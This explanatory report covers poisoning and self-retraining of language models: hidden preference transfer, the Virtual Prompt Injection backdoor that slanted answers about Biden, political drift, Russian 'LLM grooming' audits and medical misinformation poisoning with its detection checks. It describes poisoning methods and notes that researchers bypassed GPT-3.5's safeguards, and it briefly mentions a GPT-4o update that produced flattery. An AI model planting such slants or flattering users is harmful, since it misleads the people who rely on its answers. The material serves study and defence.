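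### Preferences that cross between models

Hidden transfer is usually stronger when teacher and student come from the same model, but it can also occur when they don't. To learn which shared features matter, Tang and colleagues varied the models' initial random weights, the order of the training text and the text itself. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. In every condition, some students acquired the preference, even when teacher and student had different architectures.

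In practice, transfer depends most on the teacher and student starting from the same trained model. Sharing the original random weights was not enough for strong transfer. Among Pythia students that beat every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same fully trained model, but only 6.0 points when they had begun with the same random weights and read their training text in a different order.

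Draganov and colleagues found much stronger transfer between different models using ordinary short answers instead of numbers. Their teachers favoured Catholicism, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or Joseph Stalin, and answered general requests such as "Explain what an API is." The preference passed to students from other companies in nearly all combinations, although GPT-4.1 did not produce effective data in favour of Stalin. When asked for a favourite, three further students trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3 named Reagan or Catholicism in between 6% and 96% of their answers, compared with 0% after training on clean answers.

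The next table shows these results alongside those of Cho and colleagues. The three measures are not comparable. For numbers, the table gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal, among students that beat every control; for stories, the average increase in the bias score; and for short answers, the share that named the target.

| Carrier | Student | Teacher from the same trained model | Teacher from a different model |
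|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers (Tang and colleagues) | Pythia | 35.3 | 0.8 |
| Numbers (Tang and colleagues) | OLMo | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| Stories (Cho and colleagues) | Mistral | 19.3 | 6.6 |
| Stories (Cho and colleagues) | OLMo 2 | 13.5 | −2.7 |
| Short answers on Reagan (Draganov and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 | Not tested | 74% |
| Short answers on Reagan (Draganov and colleagues) | Qwen3 | Not tested | 96% |

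The gap for numbers is even wider than it looks, because 97% of the Pythia students beat every control when the teacher was the same model, but only 19% did when the models differed in both initial weights and text order. For stories, Cho and colleagues stress that the threat remains between model families, since Mistral's score for Muslims still rose by 23.17 after training on data from Llama. They report the same figure for the larger model Qwen3-32B, so one of the two may be an error.

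The most likely reason for the difference is that short answers are still slightly related to the preference. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often detect subtle traces of it. In the pro-British data, for example, one answer listed "bin liners" among the things people forget for a party. A stricter check removed that answer, but weaker hints could remain. Any model that has read enough English can connect such wording with Britain, regardless of its weights. This explanation fits Nief and colleagues' results with Llama 3.1, which readily acquired a preference from short answers but not from numbers.

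Subtle wording may not explain every case of transfer. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) suggests that weak transfer between model families might arise because different models represent the world in similar ways. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen teacher that identified itself as GPT passed this identity to a Gemma student, although the data excluded all the names involved. Animal and plant preferences transferred between families more weakly, but the effect grew with more data.

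A developer can also train a student by letting it write the text while the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues passed on preferences this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This transfer is easier to explain, because the student can learn from the teacher's probability for "bear" even when the word never appears in the text. When they removed animal names from the probabilities, the effect dropped sharply, and between a smaller and a larger Pythia model it almost disappeared.

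### When a model retrains on its own output

How hidden transfer affects a self-retraining loop depends on which weights each generation starts from. If the company keeps fine-tuning the same chatbot, the student starts with the teacher's weights, so it already has the teacher's associations without learning them from the data. Training on the model's own output is unlikely to remove them. If the samples are random and unfiltered, they match the frequencies the model already predicts, so the training steps cancel out on average.

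If the company restarts from the same base model each time, as Meta does for its AI characters, it removes whatever earlier fine-tuning added to the weights. But the teacher and student then both come from that base model, and subliminal learning is more likely when they share a starting point. A slant against a politician could therefore return through the old version's answers about cooking and travel, even if staff deleted every answer that named him. This is an inference from experiments on models' preferences for animals and on stereotypes, and nobody appears to have tested it with a false claim about a person.

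Other features of a loop would help the association return. The company probably uses similar system prompts from month to month, which matters if Nief and colleagues are right about context. It also has far more than 500,000 answers to train on, and Feng and colleagues found that more unique examples strengthened transfer.

The argument weakens if the company trains the next generation from fresh random weights or switches to another base model. Either change should greatly reduce transfer through numbers and similar data, but not necessarily through ordinary prose that hints at the preference. Switching base models may not always reduce transfer, either. In 13 of the 30 pairs that Tang and colleagues tested with next-word probabilities, a teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than one from the student's own base model.

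Mixing in a lot of other data should also help. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poison rather than the number of poisoned answers. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. Doubling the clean data could therefore weaken a hidden preference but barely affect such a backdoor.

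All these experiments stop after one round, so they don't show whether a hidden association would grow or fade over several generations. The association may not stay hidden, because a student model that has picked up a preference for cats mentions them in stories, and those stories could become the next generation's training data. Curation could then remove the visible association or, if users liked the stories, spread it further.

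## Political figures and political claims

An attacker who wants to damage a politician, such as the invented one in the chatbot example, could try to make a chatbot describe him more coldly, so that it calls his health plan confused when it used to call it ambitious. The attacker could also try to attach a false event to his name, such as the bribe, or link his party to an unpopular theme, so that the chatbot brings up crime whenever someone asks about the party's school policy. The politician's supporters could use the same methods to get warmer answers.

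### Colder answers about Joe Biden

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot's tone negative when it discussed Joe Biden, then US president. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, they trained the chatbot Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 52,000 requests with sample answers. Before training, they replaced a small share of these with requests about Biden and subtly negative answers. The model behaved as if every question about Biden came with a hidden instruction to describe him negatively, although neither the training data nor the user's question contained that instruction. They therefore call the attack Virtual Prompt Injection.

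The researchers then asked 200 new questions about Biden and had ChatGPT rate the tone of the answers.

| Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 52 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 520 | 1% | 44.5% |

More poison than that had no further effect, probably because some questions leave little room for criticism. One asked for Biden's key achievements.

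The same OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote both Alpaca's clean training answers and the poisoned ones. When the researchers openly told it to be negative about Biden, it answered 44% of the test questions negatively, so the student, trained with 520 poisoned examples, picked up nearly all of its teacher's slant. The experiment therefore resembles a retraining loop with a compromised teacher. If each later generation copied its predecessor as closely, the slant against Biden would hardly fade, but this is an inference from a single round of training.

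The attack also worked on other subjects, and in the positive direction. The next table shows the results with 1% poison.

| Subject | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, poisoned to be negative | Positive answers, clean model | Positive answers, poisoned to be positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 82% | 97% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 35.5% | 73% |

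Yan and colleagues suggest that negative steering worked least well for abortion because the model's earlier training text already contained a lot of debate about it, while OpenAI was a recent subject with less text to override. Flattery of Biden would be harder to notice than criticism, since the clean model already wrote about him positively most of the time.

On a ten-point scale, the quality of the poisoned model's answers to general requests barely changed, from 5.1 to 5.0, but the quality of its answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3. A developer would see that drop only by asking the model about him. The researchers also found the slant hard for people to identify without consulting other sources. Poisoning also worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then answered negatively about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

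Both models are now obsolete, but researchers have also planted attitudes to political figures in newer experiments. Liang and colleagues spread disparaging remarks about Donald Trump through the output of Llama 3, and Draganov and colleagues passed on a liking for Ronald Reagan through answers to everyday requests.

An attacker can use slanted text that already exists. *Qbias* (2023) describes language models trained on partisan news headlines. Given the words "Donald Trump is a", the right-leaning model continued with "hero" and the left-leaning one with "fraud". Training on whole articles worked less well, perhaps because articles often quote people the writer disagrees with.

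### Models that drift without an attacker

A model that retrains on its own political writing can become slanted without any attacker. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for ten rounds after generation 0. They started with 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They gave each generation the original articles in 64-token blocks, and it generated a continuation of each block. They then trained the next generation on these continuations, starting from the previous generation's weights. A classifier trained on articles from outlets of known political leaning labelled the output.

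Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning, 47.9% as centrist and about 5% as left-leaning. The right-leaning share was higher in generation 0, at 54.5%, even though that model had trained on balanced human articles. After generation 2, the output shifted significantly to the right with all three text-generation methods tested.

In one example, an NBC News article criticised Donald Trump's position on immigration and the electoral interests behind it. Generation 0's version stressed his determination and left out the criticism. Generation 4's version was almost entirely praise, although nobody had planted this slant.

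The figures for later generations are less reliable. By generation 10 the text was largely incoherent, and the researchers had tested their classifier on human-written articles. Some of the measured drift may therefore reflect how the classifier labels incoherent text.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, saw a different pattern over 20 generations of models trained on tweets by US senators. Each generation was a fresh base model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a growing pool of human-written and model-written tweets. They set the share of left-wing tweets in the human data to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and used a larger model to judge the political lean of the output.

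Over the generations, neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. Where the human data was strongly left- or right-wing, the output became more moderate. But a moderate lean to the left grew stronger, and a moderate lean to the right became a lean to the left.

The two experiments may disagree because their set-ups differed. GPT-2 kept its weights, and with them its own lean, from round to round, and in the main experiment it trained on no human articles after generation 0. Kovač and colleagues discarded the old weights each round and kept adding human tweets. Their results suggest that such a loop would soften an extreme slant, but not that it would remove a false claim about an event. A false claim that a politician took a bribe can be written in a neutral tone, so a drift towards neutral text could leave it in place.

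Their results also suggest that a slant may spread only so far. When they trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, the properties of each site's text mostly affected what the models wrote in that site's style. Only three of 21 significant effects crossed from one site to another. These tests measured quality and diversity, so it's uncertain whether political slant would also stay within one style.

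### How drift differs from model collapse

Wang and colleagues argue that political drift and model collapse have different causes. Collapse comes largely from sampling errors, whereas in their theory drift comes from the direction of the training steps. They split the model's weights $\theta_t$ into an unbiased part and a biased part. If $\hat b_t$ is the direction of the biased part, a training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the loss $L$ can be described by

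$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t),\qquad c_t=\hat b_t^{\top}\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The step moves the weights by $-\eta c_t$ along the biased direction, so the bias grows when $c_t$ is negative and nothing in the training objective counteracts it. This can happen even with balanced data, if the neurons responsible for the bias are also useful for predicting the text. The equations don't give a way to find $\hat b_t$ in a real model, so they help explain drift but not predict it.

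A simulation without a language model isolates the effect. The true distribution of a number $x$ between 0 and 1 was proportional to $x(1-x)$, with a mean of 0.5. A biased starting model used $x^2(1-x)$, with a mean of 0.6. In each round, the researchers fitted a new distribution to 10,000 samples and gave more weight to samples that were likely under the previous model. Over successive rounds, the estimate moved towards 0.6 and became narrower. Without the weighting, the estimate did not shift.

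If a sample's weight is simply its density under the previous model, the first rounds are easy to calculate. Generation 0 is proportional to

$$x(1-x)\times x^2(1-x)=x^3(1-x)^2$$

and has a mean of 4/7, or about 0.571. Each later generation squares its predecessor's density, which raises the mean to 0.583 and then to 0.591. The weighting therefore builds the amplification in. The simulation shows that bias can grow without sampling errors, but not that language models behave this way. A self-retraining loop would come closest to it if the model picked its own most probable answers as training data.

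The researchers also compared 66 versions of GPT-2, from different generations and set-ups, to find the neurons involved. Changes in the weights of 553 out of 9,216 neurons correlated significantly with the share of right-leaning articles, but only one neuron's weight changes correlated with text quality. This is weak evidence that the political shift and the change in quality have separate causes, because a single neuron has little chance of also being in the other set, and quality may depend on many neurons in combination.

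A countermeasure that stops model collapse but not political drift would be better evidence that the two are separate problems. The first version of the paper reported none, since keeping 10% of the real articles in every round reduced both, as did keeping all earlier training data. In the published version, however, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that bias amplification persists even when model collapse is mitigated. A company that keeps human-written data in its training set to prevent collapse therefore can't assume that this will also prevent political drift.

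### Why drift makes a planted slant hard to attribute

If the company finds that its chatbot's answers about the politician have become colder since last month, the cause could be poisoning or drift. The share of GPT-2's articles that leaned right rose by almost 8 percentage points after one round of fine-tuning on balanced articles. A sudden jump like the one in the Biden experiment would probably stand out against such changes, but an attack that shifted the answers by a few points a month might not. This comparison is rough because the GPT-2 experiment measured the political lean of articles, while the Biden experiment measured the tone of answers about one man.

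GPT-2 drifted to the right and some of the models trained on senators' tweets drifted to the left, so neither direction is a sign of an attack.

A control experiment can separate some of the causes. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which studies social bias, compares models that retrain on synthetic biographies with a model that trains repeatedly on human data alone. The difference shows what the synthetic text contributes. To identify an attack in the same way, a company would need to run a second loop that it knows is clean, using the same questions and curation method. Even then, both explanations could be partly right, because drift could have amplified a small planted slant.

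### The Pravda network

People often cite the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, as a real case of political poisoning. According to a report by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the network has 150 domains, targets 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites collect their material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing it themselves (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Few people seem to read them. The Decoder notes that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, concluded that the network's main target was probably AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

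Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) found in a NewsGuard audit that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The audit used 15 false stories that the network spread between April 2022 and February 2025.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported much lower figures. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, eight times each. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used the link to support a claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its rules for rating answers, and for using obscure questions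 designed to evade safety filters. They also criticise it for not separating claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 from questions the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. None came from questions about the three widely debunked claims they also tested. They reason that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of questions.

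This reasoning isn't conclusive, because an attacker would also face the least competition on obscure subjects. The pattern fits deliberate flooding as well as a shortage of good sources. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes some failures to accident and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void artificially. They also call their audit preliminary. It used only 13 questions, so a few unusual ones could change the result considerably.

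Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from another Russian operation, the Social Design Agency, which is under US, British and EU sanctions. One plan involved about 200,000 web pages for Germany and monthly edits to "train" six AI platforms. The documents are evidence of the agency's intent, but they don't measure whether its plans worked.

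Audits from 2026 have produced both higher and lower figures. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation outside the Pravda network. About one answer in six supported the claims, and 52% rebutted them. In one case, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that linked senior Ukrainian officials to cryptocurrency mining at state power plants. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest figures, for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, but the organisation deliberately chose subjects with a data void.

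| Audit | Chatbots or models | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | False stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | Broad and obscure Pravda claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | Claims by another Russian group | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | Subjects with little reliable coverage | 70% and 71% |

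These figures don't form a trend, since the questions, models and rating rules all differ. The choice of questions alone could explain much of the gap between 5% and 70%. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* describes a small test by the German broadcaster NDR in which chatbots cited Pravda in only 2 of 30 queries.

### Live search and learned associations

A chatbot's false claim may come from live search or from training, as with Copilot's accusations against Bernklau. Reports about Pravda often confuse the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about "retrieved data". If a company blocks a site from its chatbot's search results, the chatbot can no longer retrieve that site's claims, but any association already in its weights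 remains.

Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots that work with web search engines, so their results can't show what the underlying models had learned. GDI likewise attributes its results to models that search for and retrieve pages. 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned Russian sites in the last three months of 2025. Those visits show that the chatbots displayed links to the sites, but not that the models had learned from them. An auditor could distinguish learned answers from retrieved ones by asking the same questions again with search turned off.

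Filters added by a model's operator can also slant its answers, independently of search and training. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes an audit by the Ukrainian initiative Policy Genome, which asked six models questions in three languages about the war in Ukraine. Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, repeated Kremlin narratives in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the English questions. It once wrote a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre, then replaced it with a refusal. The model could evidently produce the facts, so a filter is a more likely cause than poisoned training data.

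Pravda's articles could still reach training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, and raises the question of how this might affect models that train on Wikipedia. Centrum.cz cites the experiment by Souly and colleagues as proof that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model, but that experiment didn't test political claims. The network has published millions of articles, but that doesn't prove that a model has learned a political claim from them.

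A chatbot in a self-retraining loop could learn a claim it found through search if it repeats the claim in an answer and the company keeps that answer as training data. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns a false claim of this kind and the chatbot supports the claim 5% of the time. Among 5 million answers, about 25 would then support a false claim. Yan and colleagues made a quarter of the answers about Biden negative with 26 examples, but all 26 were about him, and their dataset was about 100 times smaller.

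Answers that mention a claim without endorsing it might also do some harm. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support a claim, about a third included its stories among "conflicting reports". Training on such answers could strengthen the link between a politician and an accusation just because the two appear together, although nobody in these audits retrained a model to test this.

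None of these audits, leaked plans or experiments documents a deployed model that acquired a political association through its own retraining. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is similar in that users' ratings may have helped change a deployed model, but the result was flattery. To document a political case, an investigator would have to find the association in the new version with search turned off, show that the previous version lacked it or had a weaker one, and trace the change to answers the company had kept for retraining.

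## Health information

False claims about medicines can enter a self-retraining loop by the same routes as false claims about politicians, but people who believe them may take the wrong dose or refuse a vaccine. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him.

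Nothing suggests that anyone poisoned the model, but a poisoned answer would be just as hard to trace. About a third of US adults said in March 2026 that they used AI for health information or advice.

### Why specific medical topics are exposed

Training data may contain little accurate text to counter a false claim about a rarely prescribed drug. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted medical terms in The Pile, an open collection of training text. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific drugs were among the rarest.

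Even language that doctors use every day can be rare in training data. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) found the abbreviation AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") 10,766 times in a set of hospital discharge notes, but estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte training collection, used it in that sense. Models tended to understand abbreviations less well when they appeared less often in the training data. The training collections studied also contained a noticeable share of documents that supported disputed medical claims, which models sometimes repeated. An attacker who wants to link a vaccine to an injury may therefore only need to strengthen an association already in the data.

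A model can give dangerous advice about one drug and still do well on medical exams. The English test set of MedQA, which draws on professional medical board exams, has 1,273 questions, so getting two questions about the drug wrong would lower a model's score by less than 0.2 percentage points. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights directly, without poisoning any data. The model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks.

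### Poisoning The Pile

Alber and colleagues' study, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, is the main experiment on poisoning a language model with medical falsehoods. The researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and left some of them unpoisoned as controls. The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these topics, according to TechSpot.

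The researchers easily got around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and used it to write the false articles. For each attacked topic, they generated 5,000 articles that contradicted accepted medical practice in the style of research papers. The articles averaged 600 tokens, and producing 50,000 of them cost less than $100. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, mentions a fabricated study about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

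A real attacker would have to get such articles into the parts of The Pile that anyone can contribute to. Most of its medical text comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, which the researchers consider relatively safe because of peer review, but a large share comes from a general crawl of the web. The researchers also consider Wikipedia safe, which seems optimistic given Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how much of it someone could alter before it is copied.

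The researchers trained seven 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, one of them on clean text. For the other six, false articles about one of the three fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the attacked topics and, according to TechSpot, about other medical subjects too.

These shares are large. Half a percent of the 31.4 billion training tokens is 157 million tokens, about five times the length of the 50,000 articles, so the researchers must have repeated the articles several times. Removing duplicates would therefore again weaken the attack.

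The researchers then tried much smaller amounts of poison, using misinformation about vaccines. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 10% of answers contained wrong information when the poison made up 0.01% of the training data, and that over 7% were harmful at 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers' result for 100 billion training tokens. Poisoning one million of them (0.001%) took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and increased harmful content by 4.8%. This almost certainly means percentage points, because a relative rise of 4.8% would not have been statistically significant in a sample of a few hundred passages.

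The researchers measured harm by having the models complete the openings of texts and manually reviewing hundreds of the results. Six of the ten vaccine openings were about risks, side effects, safety or dangers. The 7% rate therefore applies to text that is likely to lead to a discussion of harm, and a chatbot's rate on everyday health questions could be lower.

Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles. The estimate assumes that every model needs the same percentage of poisoned data. If the number of poisoned documents matters more, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, far fewer might be enough.

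Three possible remedies did not significantly reduce harmful output: telling the model to follow evidence-based medicine, supplying it with relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning another poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. However, the researchers had not trained these models to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a finished chatbot.

### Why benchmarks missed the damage

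TechSpot reports that the poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, which together contain about 6,500 questions. The similar scores are not very surprising, because few of the questions can have been about the attacked topics. Models this small also probably score little better than chance on medical exams, so their scores had little room to fall.

In a newer experiment with a larger model and a better control, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained one copy of the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 on a false statement about the spleen and another on matching true statements. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the falsely trained copy scored 8.0 percentage points below the original model but only 0.2 points below the truthfully trained one. A developer would have noticed the drop but could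 not have told from it that the training text was false.

Asking a model directly about a planted falsehood doesn't always reveal its influence. Tian and Rizoiu planted false capital cities in language models and used a fixed rule to choose a capital from each model's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Two small models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 choices that switched from the true capital to the planted one in the smaller model, and 12 of 18 in the larger. A model might state the correct use of a drug when asked but rely on a planted false claim when it recommends a treatment, although the experiment did not test this.

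### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph instead of relying on its exam results. A knowledge graph is a database of facts that each link two concepts, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. The team used one called BIOS, which an algorithm compiled from PubMed, and reduced it to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts.

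If a model's answer includes the statement "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", GPT-4 extracts it as a concept, a relationship and a second concept. A smaller language model then finds the closest match in the graph for each part, which gives "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke". The graph doesn't contain this fact, so the program would normally reject the statement. But the original contained a negation, so the program reverses the verdict and accepts it.

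The check had a recall of 91.9%, which is the share of harmful passages it flagged. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that were really harmful, was 80.3%. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.803\times0.919}{0.803+0.919}\approx0.857$$

The check often flags harmless passages, a serious weakness that the F1 score does not reveal. Alber and colleagues also report that the check classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. Together, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. The next table applies the same error rates to a model that gives harmful answers 7% of the time.

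| Per 1,000 passages | Test set | Model with 7% harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 715 | 70 |
| Harmful and flagged | 657 | 64 |
| Harmless but flagged | 161 | 525 |
| Share of flagged passages that are harmful | 80% | 11% |

A company could hardly withhold almost six in ten of its chatbot's medical answers from users. It could more easily exclude them from the next model's training data, but this would discard more than half of the harmless answers.

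False alarms are likely because the check rejects any positive claim that is missing from the graph, even if it is true. It also accepts any denial of a missing claim. If the graph doesn't yet show that a new vaccine prevents a disease, the check would reject the true statement that the vaccine prevents it and accept the false statement that it doesn't. The three-part format also has no obvious place for a dose, so a statement that names the right drug but a dangerous dose could pass.

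The check also cannot catch slanted emphasis or omissions, but for a different reason. It tests one statement at a time, so it would reject nothing in an answer that lists ten real side effects of a vaccine and never mentions the disease the vaccine prevents.

### When doubt buries the advice

An attacker can exploit this gap by weakening a health message without making any false claims. For example, a chatbot could correctly say that doctors recommend a vaccine for all infants, then spend six sentences on rare side effects, worried parents and the need for more research. Each sentence could be true, but a parent might no longer know what to do. In the political audits, chatbots did something similar when they listed Pravda's stories among "conflicting reports".

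DeVerna and colleagues cite experiments in which anti-vaccine messages made people more hesitant about vaccines, although such messages can contain false claims as well as doubt. *VaxGuard* (2025) presents a dataset of vaccine misinformation that language models wrote in roles such as conspiracy theorist and fearmonger. The dataset is for training and testing detectors, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on such text would stop giving clear advice.

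An experiment by Tian and Rizoiu comes closer, though it concerned the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 rather than health. In New South Wales, 183 people faced legal action over the fires, but police had charged only 24 with lighting them deliberately. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people there for arson. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on these posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

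Some answers repeated the story of the arrests without the inflated number. Models also gave such answers after training on misleadingly worded text that had the correct figure of 24. This suggests correcting the numbers in a frightening story about a vaccine might not remove the fear from a model's answers. The experiment covered one round of training on real misinformation, and the researchers chose the training text.

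Nobody appears to have measured whether poisoning can make a model obscure sound health advice with doubts. The closest measurement is of advice lost when a model retrained on its own output without an attacker.

### Medical models that retrain on their own output

Hospitals could accidentally create a loop in which models retrain on their own output. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* that 31.5% of US hospitals in a 2024 survey used generative AI in clinical work. The text it drafts stays in patients' records, and developers may train later models on those records.

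He and colleagues simulated this with several kinds of medical data. They trained generation 0 on real data, then trained four more generations, each only on its predecessor's output. They started every generation of the text models from the same base model, so any loss had to come from the data.

In one test, GPT-2 wrote instructions for patients leaving intensive care, based on their diagnoses and medications. The amount of useful guidance, such as when to take a medicine or see a doctor, fell by 85%. By generation 4, the model wrote nearly twice as much boilerplate, such as "it was a pleasure", so a patient would have had trouble finding the advice.

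| Measure | Start | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful phrases per 1,000 words of discharge instructions | 7.89 | 1.18 |
| Different words in X-ray reports written without images | 12,078 | About 200 |
| Unique reports among those based on real X-rays | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Reports giving false reassurance about real X-rays | 13.3% | 40.3% |
| Men among the patients in generated X-rays | 53% | 70% |

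Rare findings declined the most. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from a sample of the reports written without images, while pneumonia and other common diagnoses remained. In the generated X-rays, signs of pneumonia became less common, but enlarged hearts appeared about as often as before.

By generation 4, the model wrote "no acute findings" in four out of ten reports on patients with a serious condition. This false reassurance is especially worrying because the model was trained on real X-rays in every round, and only the reports were synthetic.

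Some of the figures contradict each other. He and colleagues say that the model's detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, but also that it found a collapsed lung in 95.2% of all images and that 95.2% of its reports called the image normal. Perhaps one of the counts included phrases such as "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung). They also give the fall in an overall safety score as both 55% and 70%. The direction of the changes is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

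A larger model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, behaved differently when it retrained on its own notes about glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary more than tripled, but terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer. Measuring variety by vocabulary size would therefore have made the model appear to be improving.

### Whether real data or doctors prevented the loss

He and colleagues also mixed real X-ray reports into each generation's training set. The table gives generation 4's perplexity on real reports, where lower is better. Generation 0's was about 5.4.

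| Real reports in each training set | Generation 4's perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

Even 25% real data prevented most of the damage on this measure, but the model's reports still contained only 43 different words. Selecting the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones, and the most unusual real reports, raised the number to 93.

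Using up to five times as much synthetic text, without any real reports, did not help. Average perplexity was even higher, at 346.6, but the results varied too much to show that more text makes the problem worse. When half of the X-ray images in the training set were real, the share of men stayed close to its original level. He and colleagues conclude that developers may need at least 50% to 75% real data, and that even this may not fully prevent the loss.

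Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable, without knowing which generation of the model had written each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65% after one round of retraining, and an average of 88% after two and three rounds. The doctors recognized the decline, but nobody trained the next generation on their corrected versions, so the experiment did not test whether clinicians could prevent it.

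He and colleagues nevertheless recommend that a clinician approve any AI-written document for patients. They argue that busy staff would otherwise let fluent but unsafe text through. This is plausible, but the physicians in their study were not working under those conditions. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* also calls for experts to verify synthetic medical data, and notes that hardly anyone has tested models trained on such data in prospective clinical studies.

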